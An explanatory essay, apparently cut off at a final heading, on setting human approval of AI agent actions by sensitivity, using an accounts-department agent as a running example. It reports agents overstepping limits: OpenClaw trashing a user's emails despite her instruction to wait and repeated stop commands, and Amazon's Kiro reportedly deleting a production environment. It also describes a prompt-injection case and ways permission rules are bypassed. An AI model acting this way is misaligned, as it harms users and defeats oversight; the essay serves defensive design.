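# Human Approval of AI Agent Actions, Set by How Sensitive the Action Is

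## How agents act, and where a person can stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. A chatbot answers a question with text and leaves the reader to decide what to do about it, whereas an agent can read files, send messages, change records and move money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on a definition, but that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, to achieve a user's goal.

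A company that uses agents has to decide which of these steps need a person's approval before the agent takes them. Approving every step uses up the time the agent should save, but with no approvals the company finds mistakes only after they have happened. One possible rule bases approval on how sensitive an action is, regardless of who asked for it. Sensitivity here means how much harm the action could do if it were wrong and how hard that harm would be to undo.

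Take an agent in a company's accounts department. It can reach the company's files, its email and its banking software, and eight of the things it could do are these:

1. read an invoice
2. read the payroll file
3. draft a payment
4. pay 300 euros to a known supplier
5. pay 30,000 euros
6. change a supplier's bank details
7. email a spreadsheet to an outside auditor
8. permanently delete last year's invoices

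The fourth and fifth use the same banking tool but are different actions, because an action is one use of a tool with its exact details, such as the amount and the receiving account.

### From instruction to effect

Suppose a clerk tells the agent to settle a supplier's invoice for 300 euros. The clerk is the requester, the person or system whose instruction leads the agent to propose an action. The agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. The surrounding software sends the model the clerk's message and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model works out a plan to find the invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. It then writes a request for the first step in a fixed format, naming a tool and filling in its inputs. Software outside the model reads the request, opens the invoice and sends the contents back as text. The model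 writes the next request, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

*How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." For the payment, the model only produces a few lines of text with the name of the banking tool, an amount and an account number. No money moves until other software reads those lines and calls the bank, so a check can go between the model's output and that call.

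*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the check belongs at every such request, including requests that only read. It applies an old principle of computer security called complete mediation, under which a system checks each attempted access at the point of use instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The review argues for this because what an agent ends up doing can differ from what a person asked for. By the time the model writes an account number, it has read documents and tool results that the clerk never saw, and some of these may contain text that an attacker planted.

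The company does not always control the point where the check would go. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives notice of a call only after it has finished. The customer can turn the tool on or off but cannot hold an individual search for approval. Agents that operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard are hard to check for a different reason. IMDA points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same computer, without any specially defined tools. Someone reviewing a request to click on a certain spot may not be able to tell from the request that the button there sends a payment.

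### Allow, ask or deny

The checking software can allow an action to run at once, ask a person and hold the action until they decide, or deny it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, applies allow, ask and deny rules that its users write. A typical question, shown in Anthropic's documentation, includes a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and four options. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about similar commands, say yes and let an automatic reviewer (a separate model or program that decides in a person's place) take over, or say no. The second option creates a standing approval, which is a yes in advance to a whole class of actions.

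"Deny" and "ask" belong to two different decisions, permission and approval. Permission is whether an action is allowed at all for this requester and this agent. Approval is a person's yes to an action that the rules permit but that may not run without it. The approver is the person who gives or refuses approval, and the approval gate is the point in the software that holds the action until they decide. Lecture slides from UT Austin present the same distinction as two questions for anyone setting up an agent: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

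Permission and approval are separate in practice, because approving an action cannot supply a missing permission. If the company bars the accounts agent from the payroll file, and a clerk who has no access to payroll approves a request to open it, the file should stay closed. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves. Even with permission to pay suppliers, the agent may still need someone's approval before 30,000 euros leave the account.

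The order in which agent software checks its rules can determine whether a person is asked to approve an action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. Docker's agent software uses the same three types of rule but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. Suppose an accounts department writes one rule that allows every use of the banking tool and another that requires approval for any payment to a new account. In Claude Code's order, a payment to a new account waits for a person's approval, but in Docker's order, the allow rule matches first and the payment goes through without approval.

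Rules also match the name or wording of a request, which doesn't reliably show what the request will do. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which programmers use to publish their changes, misses the same command written slightly differently. *Policy as code*, documentation for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, says that an agent barred from using the file-writing tool can still write files if it is allowed to run general commands. So blocking a tool called "delete invoice" achieves little if the accounts agent can also run commands on the machine that stores the invoices.

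Some designs try to sort tools by their consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a checkpoint between agent and tool that applies rules about actions such as spending, deleting and sending. It classifies each tool once, from the tool's description, and does not look at the inputs of a particular request, so it would treat a 300-euro payment the same as a 30,000-euro one.

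### Why an instruction is not an approval gate

Someone new to agents might skip this machinery and just tell the agent to check first. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through ordinary chat apps. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

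Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about what followed, with a screenshot of the conversation. The agent ran one command after another, including one labeled "Nuclear option", to trash old messages. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, a Mac mini, to shut it down.

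How much she lost is unclear. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the "entire inbox", but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the material so work can continue. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction was lost in the process. Compaction may not fully explain the failure, though. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, its reply began "Yes, I remember."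 This is weak evidence, because her question may have reintroduced the instruction.

The exact cause hardly matters for approval design. Whether the instruction was lost or had no effect, the model wrote a request to delete, and nothing outside the model blocked it. An approval gate does not depend on the model's memory. Its rule, such as "ask before any deletion", is stored in the checking software's settings rather than in the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it. With that rule in place, the first command to trash Yue's messages would have waited for her answer.

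The makers of these systems also distinguish instructions from enforcement. Anthropic writes that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, which describes the standing instructions OpenClaw gives its model, calls the safety text in them "advisory" and refers users to approvals and tool rules for enforcement. This documentation is current and does not show which settings Yue had in February. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), calls for human approval of payments, deletion of critical data and messages to outsiders. It says that organisations can enforce this through permission gates and approval workflows, "not just prompt-layer instructions."

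Instructions still have some value, because an approver has less to catch when the agent seldom proposes a bad deletion. Yue's instructions had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that success also made her, as she put it, "overconfident". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger a process that the test never had.

An approval gate can fail if, for example, it has no safe rule for when it cannot reach an approver. OpenClaw's current version denies the command by default in that case. If it allowed commands instead, they would run without approval whenever the approver's phone was off.

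### Before, during or afterwards

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or check afterwards what it did. If the person does nothing, an action that needs approval waits, but a watched action goes ahead. To stop it, the watcher has to notice the problem, decide to act and interrupt the agent in time. Someone who checks afterwards can't stop the action, because it has already happened.

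Yue's evening shows how demanding the watcher's job is. She was looking at the right screen, saw within minutes that something was wrong and said so four times. Her messages failed because they were further instructions to the same model, through the same chat. Ending the program on the machine that ran it did work. A stop control therefore has to sit outside the model, for the same reason that a gate does. Speed is a problem even for a good stop control. IMDA warns that agents decide so fast that oversight may struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

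Checking afterwards suits actions that someone can reverse. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, lets an agent handle password resets, access requests and status inquiries without an engineer's approval. These make up about 60 per cent of its internal IT tickets. A reviewer checks a sample of the agent's records at regular intervals. The company accepts this because every one of these actions can be undone, so a mistake found days later does little harm. If an agent permanently deleted last year's invoices, a reviewer could discover the deletion but not restore them.

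Most real arrangements mix the three. IMDA describes a range that starts with a person approving every action. At the next level, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment or database change, and can step in at other times. Further along, the agent asks for approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the far end, it never asks, and the organisation may audit its work later. A company can choose different points on this range for different actions by the same agent. The accounts agent could read invoices under an occasional audit, draft payments while a clerk watches, and wait for approval before sending 30,000 euros.

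## What makes an action sensitive

To decide which of the accounts agent's actions should wait for a person, a company needs some way to compare how sensitive they are. Sensitivity has six parts:

- reversibility, or how much of the harm would remain after the company had done what it could to put things right
- the size of the possible loss
- the number of people or systems the action affects
- the effect on outsiders, such as suppliers and customers, who did not choose to use the agent
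- the confidentiality of any data the action reveals, and who would see them
- the legal effect, such as settling a debt, entering a contract or breaking a duty to keep records

Simpler schemes use only a few of these criteria. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sort an agent's tools into low, medium and high risk by whether someone can undo the effect, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers value. Reading and searching are low risk, moving a file is medium, and sending email, deleting files and transferring money are high.

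### Undoing an action

Reversibility has the most exact definitions of the six parts. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, calls an action reversible if some later action would leave the world exactly as it was before. An action is compensable if it cannot be undone exactly but a follow-up leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no such follow-up exists or its cost is prohibitive. These categories come from 1980s database research on long transactions that fail halfway. A refund is an example of compensation, because the customer has the money back but the books now show two transfers and the bank may have charged a fee.

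Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Read an invoice |
| Restorable | The agent can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Correct a figure in an internal spreadsheet that keeps old versions |
| Compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Book a train ticket that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
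| Hard to recover | A person or an outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Pay the wrong account and ask the bank to get the money back |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Email the payroll file to a stranger |

They suggest that an agent act alone when an action has no effect, and act and then notify someone when the action is restorable. For compensable actions, it should ask for approval or stay within a budget that someone approved in advance. It should ask every time an action is hard to recover from, and never take an irreversible action without a person's authorisation.

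Fewer actions are "restorable" than it might seem, because an action qualifies only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the change. Even if a log of everything the agent did supplies the record, nobody may have the authority to restore the earlier state.

Restoring an earlier version can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a program edited a text file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the program's edit. In all four test files, this also erased the other writer's work. A merge that compared the versions removed only the program's edit. When both changes fell on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to resolve.

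So an undo command is little evidence that a company can undo the harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one computer does not retract a version the company has already released. Similarly, a clerk can restore a supplier's old bank account number within seconds, but any payment made in the meantime has gone to whoever holds the new account.

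### Pairs that differ in one feature

Reversibility alone can justify requiring approval for one action and not another. An agent that tidies an inbox can move a message to the trash or delete it permanently. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete*, documentation for programs that work with Gmail, warns that permanent deletion "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. Both actions tidy the inbox by removing the same person's message, and they differ only in reversibility, so the agent can use the trash freely while a person approves permanent deletions. The company could also block permanent deletion, which would make the agent's work less sensitive without adding approvals.

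A programming agent could upload the same code to a private or a public repository, which is a shared store for a project's files and their history. The company knows who can open the private one. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* explains that removing someone's access to a private repository also deletes their forks, which are linked copies on GitHub, but not copies on their own computer. If the upload was a mistake, the company can at least ask the people who had access to delete the copies on their computers.

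Strangers may have copied the code from the public repository before anyone notices. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that material can survive in other people's copies and in cached pages after its owner removes it. GitHub advises treating any uploaded password as compromised and changing it, which makes the old one useless. A company has no equivalent remedy for published source code or customer lists.

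The choice of repository affects several parts of an action's sensitivity at once, unlike the choice between trash and deletion. Because a public upload has a different audience, it is harder to reverse than a private one, reaches more people and reveals the data to outsiders.

Legal effect can also make one action more sensitive than another. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The agent may draft a message about the change and place a temporary hold on a fare, which it can release. Buying the ticket, however, commits the company to a contract. The agent here can rebook on its own only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the fare rises by at most 200. An international trip or a larger increase goes to a person.

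### What sensitivity leaves out

Sensitivity is separate from the chance of error, though people easily confuse the two. An agent that gets one draft payment in ten wrong is annoying, but a clerk can delete the bad drafts. An agent that sends one in a thousand 30,000-euro payments to the wrong account makes far fewer errors but could do much more harm. The chance of error should also affect whether the agent asks for approval, but it should be assessed separately because a better model can reduce it without changing the possible loss.

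An agent's confidence is the model's own estimate of whether it is right, and that estimate may be poor. A model fooled by a forged invoice may be quite sure that it is paying the right account. Armesto and Kolb treat confidence separately from severity, which determines how confident an agent must be before it may act alone. A reversible formatting change requires little confidence, whereas a legal commitment requires a lot.

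A document's secrecy label, such as "confidential", is also a poor guide, because it stays the same whatever the agent does with the document. The payroll file has the same label whether the agent reads it for someone in the payroll team or emails it to a stranger. Suppliers print their bank details on every invoice, so those details are hardly secret, but changing them in the company's records could redirect every later payment.

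An action's sensitivity can depend more on what the agent has already read than on the label of the file it is handling now. An email that would be harmless at the start of a session may carry payroll data an hour later. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

### Adding the parts or letting the worst one decide

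A company could score each part from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm). The table scores the eight accounts actions this way. A possible loss of up to 1,000 euros scores 1, up to 10,000 euros scores 2, and anything larger scores 3. The remaining scores are judgments, and they assume that the auditor's spreadsheet contains customers' personal data and that the company has no other copy of the invoices.

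| Action | Undoing | Loss | Number affected | Outsiders | Confidentiality | Legal effect | Highest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read the payroll file | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Draft a payment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay 300 euros to a known supplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pay 30,000 euros | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
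| Change a supplier's bank details | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Email a spreadsheet to an outside auditor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Permanently delete last year's invoices | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The deletion scores 3 for legal effect because tax law in many countries requires companies to keep their invoices for years. Reading the payroll file scores 0 for undoing because it leaves the file unchanged. Disclosing the file to the wrong clerk can't be undone, but permission rules should prevent that before approval comes up.

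For these eight actions, the sum and the highest score lead to much the same decisions. A company that requires approval when the sum is above 7 would review the same four actions as one that requires it when any single score is 3. The two methods give different results when an action is severe in only one or two ways. Suppose the agent permanently deletes the only copy of an internal forecast that took weeks to prepare. This might score 3 for undoing, 2 for loss and 0 for everything else, a total of 5. The routine 300-euro payment also totals 5, so a company that uses the sum can't require approval for the deletion without also requiring it for the payment.

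Adding the scores also counts some harms several times. The auditor's spreadsheet totals 13 largely because one fact, that an outsider will hold the data, raises the scores for undoing, outsiders, confidentiality and legal effect.

Several designs rate an action by the most severe finding about it. Waghmare and Sufi assign an action to the class of its most serious effect. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that keeps the more severe of two findings, one from fixed rules and one from a language model. Work on business and human rights offers an older precedent. The commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, judges the severity of a company's impact on people by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it. The commentary does not specify whether an impact must be bad on all three counts, but the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's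 *Severe Human Rights Impact* calls an impact severe if it has "one or more" of these characteristics.

The score for undoing an action should measure the harm that would remain after any attempt to undo it. If it measured only whether the action can be reversed, this rule would require people to approve trivial actions. A thank-you email to a supplier would score a 3 because nobody can recall it, even though an unnecessary one does almost no harm. The score would also be too low for actions that are easy to reverse but do serious harm before anyone reverses them.

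A harder problem is that the highest score doesn't reflect how actions add up. A hundred 300-euro payments each score 1, although together they move 30,000 euros. Armesto and Kolb argue that a series of actions needs its own limits, because steps that are acceptable one by one can be unacceptable together. Their example is a company that lets a person draft payments or approve them, but not do both in one workflow.

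Sums are useful, however, for comparing whole plans. Iyer and Babu give low-, medium- and high-risk tools weights of 0, 1 and 4 and add the weights along each route to a goal. They set the high weight at 4 so that one high-risk step counts for more than a short series of medium ones. The total helps select the safer route, but whether a tool needs authorisation depends on its own label. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) similarly computes both a cumulative loss and a hard gate for a series of actions. An accounts department could do the same by asking for approval of any action with a score of 3 and setting a daily limit on payments that nobody has approved individually.

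No method of combining scores can fix unreliable scores, and even reversibility alone is hard to judge. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools that he and Waghmare had classified and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Because the reviewer was a co-author working from AI suggestions, the figures do not establish which ratings were right, but they show how much depends on such assumptions. Iyer and Babu choose the higher label in doubtful cases because they would rather add an extra check than risk letting a dangerous action through.

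### When asking is worth its cost

The scores rank actions, but they do not show where asking starts to pay. For that, a company can compare the expected cost of acting at once with the expected cost of asking first. It needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- r, the catch rate, or the share of wrong actions that the approver stops
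- c, the cost of asking, including the approver's time and the delay
- f, the chance that the approver refuses a good action
- B, the benefit that the company loses when that happens

If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the company always pays c. Some wrong actions still get through, which costs p × (1 − r) × L on average, and refusals of good actions cost (1 − p) × f × B. Asking is better when these three costs add up to less than p × L. Rearranged, the rule is to ask when

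p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that asking prevents on average, and the right side is what asking costs. Sensitivity enters through L.

Suppose the accounts agent gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, the approver catches 90% of the wrong ones and never refuses a good one, and each question costs 1 euro (two minutes of a clerk's time at 30 euros an hour). For a possible loss of 300 euros, asking saves an average of 0.005 × 0.9 × 300 = 1.35 euros, only 35 cents more than the question costs. For a possible loss of 30,000 euros, it saves an average of 135 euros. Asking breaks even at a possible loss of about 222 euros.

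Small changes reverse the decision for the 300-euro payment. If the approver catches only half of the wrong payments, the saving falls to 75 cents and asking costs more than it saves. The same happens if the approver refuses 1% of good payments and each refusal costs the company 40 euros in late fees and extra work, because the cost of asking rises to about 1.40 euros. Neither change affects the decision for the 30,000-euro payment. Asking about that payment would still save more than it costs if the agent got only one payment in 20,000 wrong.

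Many harms, such as a leaked payroll file, have no obvious price, but the rule doesn't need an exact figure. With the same error rate, catch rate and cost of asking, the company only has to judge whether the leak would be worse than losing 222 euros, and it plainly would be. The estimate should include harm to employees, suppliers and customers, because a company that counts only its own losses will ask for approval too rarely when actions could harm other people.

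The chance of error also varies by action. A fraudster gains more from a forged change of bank details than from a forged 300-euro invoice, so the more sensitive request may also be more likely to be forged. The catch rate is uncertain too, and may fall as the approver is asked more questions. An approver who clicks yes without reading catches nothing, so asking wastes time however large the possible loss.

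Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out the underlying reasoning for an earlier kind of software assistant. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the person wanted help, or did nothing. Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. The following values illustrate the method:

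| | The person wants help | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the person wants help is q, acting has an expected value of q, asking has 0.6 + 0.2q, and doing nothing has 0.8 − 0.6q. Doing nothing is best when q is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 75%, and acting is best above 75%. The program can act on weaker evidence when an unwanted action does less harm. For example, if an unwanted action has a value of 0.4 instead of 0, the program should act once q passes 50%.

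The rule for payments is Horvitz's comparison between asking and acting, with outcomes measured in money instead of on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with acting at once, asking gains r × L − c when the action is wrong and costs c + f × B when it is good. Weighting the gain by p and the cost by 1 − p gives the same inequality.

Horvitz also pointed out that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, without calculating them, but that any threshold implies some set of values. An approval limit in an accounts department works the same way. If each question costs 1 euro, and the person asked catches 90% of wrong payments and never refuses a correct one, a company that asks only about payments above 5,000 euros is behaving as if its agent got one payment in 4,500 wrong. If the true rate is one in 200, the limit is far too high.

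Mistakes in LookOut did little harm, since the worst result was an unwanted calendar window. Horvitz was mostly concerned with interrupting people needlessly, and noted that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work. For agents that can move money, both needless interruptions and the consequences of a wrong action matter.

### How often agents take sensitive actions

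The total burden of asking for approval depends on how many actions require it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated this from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Claude's public API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval.

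To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the sampled calls instead of reading the calls themselves. Claude classified each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and the researchers checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude could not see whether an action had real effects. Some of the financial trades may have been simulations, and many of the apparent data thefts were probably security tests.

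The 73% also doesn't measure approval, because a person can take part in a conversation without approving the particular call. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for instance when the text contained a person's message that the agent was only analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

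If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company that required approval only for those would interrupt its agent about once in 125 actions. An accounts department would probably have more interruptions, because nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files a hundred times in one job and each edit counted separately. A 30,000-euro payment may also deserve approval even if the bank could recover the money.

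How often a person is asked for approval can depend on the choice of tasks and threshold. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless benchmark tasks in seven domains and counted how often their software would have asked. Under its default policy, which covers compensable actions and anything more severe, it would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. Under a policy covering only high-severity actions, it would have done so for 1,087 calls, or 12%.

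Agents may also be gaining more power to change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein rated the stakes with a US database that scores occupations from 0 to 100 by the impact of their decisions. Most tools that change things support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing quickly. Each rating applies to the occupation a tool supports, so it shows little about any single action.

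## Should the rule follow the action or the person who asked?

The accounts agent takes instructions from clerks and from the finance director. A company that trusts the director with large decisions may want the agent to act at once on the director's instructions and to wait for approval only when a clerk gives them. The alternative is a rule that looks at the action, whoever asked for it. The argument for that rule has three premises and a conclusion:

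1. The harm an action does depends on its effect, not on who requested it.
2. An agent working for a senior person can still misread an instruction or pick the wrong target.
3. The requester's identity is weak evidence that the requester wanted this exact action.
4. So whether an action needs approval should depend on the action.

### Whether the harm depends on who asked

If the agent pays 30,000 euros to the wrong account, the company loses the same amount whether a clerk or the director gave the instruction. Most of what makes an action sensitive stays the same no matter who asks for it, but confidentiality and legal effect can depend on the people involved.

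The harm from opening a payroll file depends on who receives the data. If the agent opens it for the payroll manager, nobody learns anything they shouldn't, but a clerk in another team would find out what colleagues earn. The requester matters only as the recipient, so a company can treat the recipient as one of the action's exact details, like the account that receives a payment.

In many legal systems, an order binds a company only if the person who placed it had authority to act for the company, or reasonably appeared to. An order that an AI agent places in a director's name may therefore bind the company when the same order in a clerk's name would not. If anything, this is a reason to check the director's orders more carefully.

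The first premise holds, then, provided that the details of an action include who receives any information and in whose name the agent acts.

### Mistakes made for senior people

Summer Yue's expertise did not stop OpenClaw from running commands to clear out her inbox. Senior people can also give an agent more power to do damage, because they tend to have broader permissions.

A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows how broad permissions can matter, though accounts of the cause differ. Customers in one region lost a tool for tracking their cloud spending. PC Gamer relays reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default,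 but that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". Even by Amazon's account, excess permissions contributed to the outage. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. As Amazon describes it, that requirement depends on the system, not the engineer's rank.

Seniority could still reduce the chance of a mistake. Suppose the director writes clearer instructions than the clerk, so the agent gets 0.25% of the director's payments wrong instead of 0.5%. With the same catch rate and cost of asking as before, asking breaks even at a possible loss of about 444 euros instead of 222. If the director has to answer personally, taking two minutes that cost 5 euros, the break-even point rises to about 2,222 euros. For a 30,000-euro payment, asking would still prevent an average loss of 67.50 euros.

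A rule that ignores the requester would therefore interrupt the director too often over payments of a few hundred to about two thousand euros. The company could set a separate threshold for the director, but it would need good evidence that the error rates differ. In 1,000 payments each, the company should expect about five errors for the clerk and two or three for the director, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

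### What the requester's identity proves

When the director uses the banking software directly, the same person logs in and types the amount and account number. With an agent, this may no longer be true. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The director's login is equally valid whether the agent then proposes the right account or a fraudster's, so it can't be used to tell the two payments apart.

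In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive extra output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the extra output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

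The compiler got some of its authority from the customer who ran it and the rest from Tymshare. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two.

Text that an agent reads can confuse it in the same way. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, describes a hypothetical agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. An attacker has written an instruction in one ledger to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent's original permissions covered this step because its task included contacting the processor's support desk about certain problems. Surapani and colleagues treat such attacks, known as prompt injection, as a variant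 of the confused deputy, because the agent follows untrusted text using the authority of the person who set the task.

Hardy's customer had no right to alter the billing file, so the system could have prevented the damage by checking the customer's own permissions. Silverlock proposes a similar check for agents, which lets an agent do only what the approved task, the requester and the agent's software are all allowed to do. This protects the company from a clerk who uses the agent to reach the payroll file. It does not stop the director's agent from paying a forged invoice for 30,000 euros, because the director has permission to pay that amount.

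Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have handed the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not have directed any output to the billing file without a ticket for that too. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommend the same shift for agents, with systems checking for proof that a request is authorised instead of checking who is making it. The accounts agent might receive a single-use permission to pay 300 euros to one supplier's account, and a forged invoice could not redirect the payment.

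Someone still has to choose the amount and the account before issuing that permission, so in effect a person approves the payment in advance. Approving in advance is hard for open-ended tasks. Bucci and colleagues note that nobody can know beforehand which permissions an agent will need, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

Checking who made a request still helps keep out people who should not be instructing the agent. The requester's identity is also better evidence of intent when they spelled out the details. But for an instruction such as "pay the overdue invoices", it is very little evidence of whether the requester wanted a particular payment.

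### What the requester's role should decide

The argument's premises support only the conclusion that seniority should not excuse an action from approval. The requester's authority still has to count somewhere. For example, a clerk should not be able to open the payroll file just because reading it changes nothing.

Most companies handle this through role-based access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed it as an alternative to discretionary access control, under which whoever creates a file can decide who else may use it. They argued that this was inappropriate for many businesses and civilian agencies. Under role-based control, the organisation assigns permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and people receive permissions only through their roles. The model has three rules:

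- A person can do something in the system only while acting in a role.
- The organisation must have authorised that person for that role.
- The organisation must have authorised that role for what the person is trying to do.

NIST, the US standards agency, says that roles change less often than people and permissions do, which makes access easier to manage and review. If a clerk moves to the payroll team, the company changes the clerk's role instead of editing the access list of every file.

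The requester's role should determine which actions are permitted, but the action itself should determine whether anyone has to approve it. Roles are too coarse to determine when approval is needed, because permission to pay suppliers covers fraudulent payments as well as correct ones. The approver's role should determine which actions they can approve, so a finance director can approve more than a clerk.

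Permissions are harder to set when a team shares an agent. Silverlock imagines an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. The agent can keep a separate session for each person or use only the permissions they have in common, but either option makes it less useful as a shared assistant. Silverlock considers the general problem unsolved.

### When the request already contains the approval

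An explicit request can make it redundant to ask the requester for approval. Suppose the director types out the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account number, and the agent proposes exactly that payment. If the agent asks the director to confirm the payment, the director might notice a typing error but will otherwise approve the same details again.

A person's request can safely count as approval only if it fixes every detail on which the harm depends. European payment law similarly ties a customer's authentication of an online payment to a specific amount and payee. "Pay Hartmann what we owe them" names a supplier but leaves the agent to find the amount and the account in documents that somebody else wrote. The request also has to arrive through a channel that content from those documents cannot enter. Software outside the model has to compare the action with the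 request, because a model fooled by a forged invoice may report a match.

Even an exact match does not replace approval by a second person. It rules out a change by the agent, but the director may have copied the account number from a forged letter, someone else may be using the director's account, or the director may be stealing from the company. A second person might catch these problems, while asking the director again would probably get the same answer.

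### Users who accept more risk

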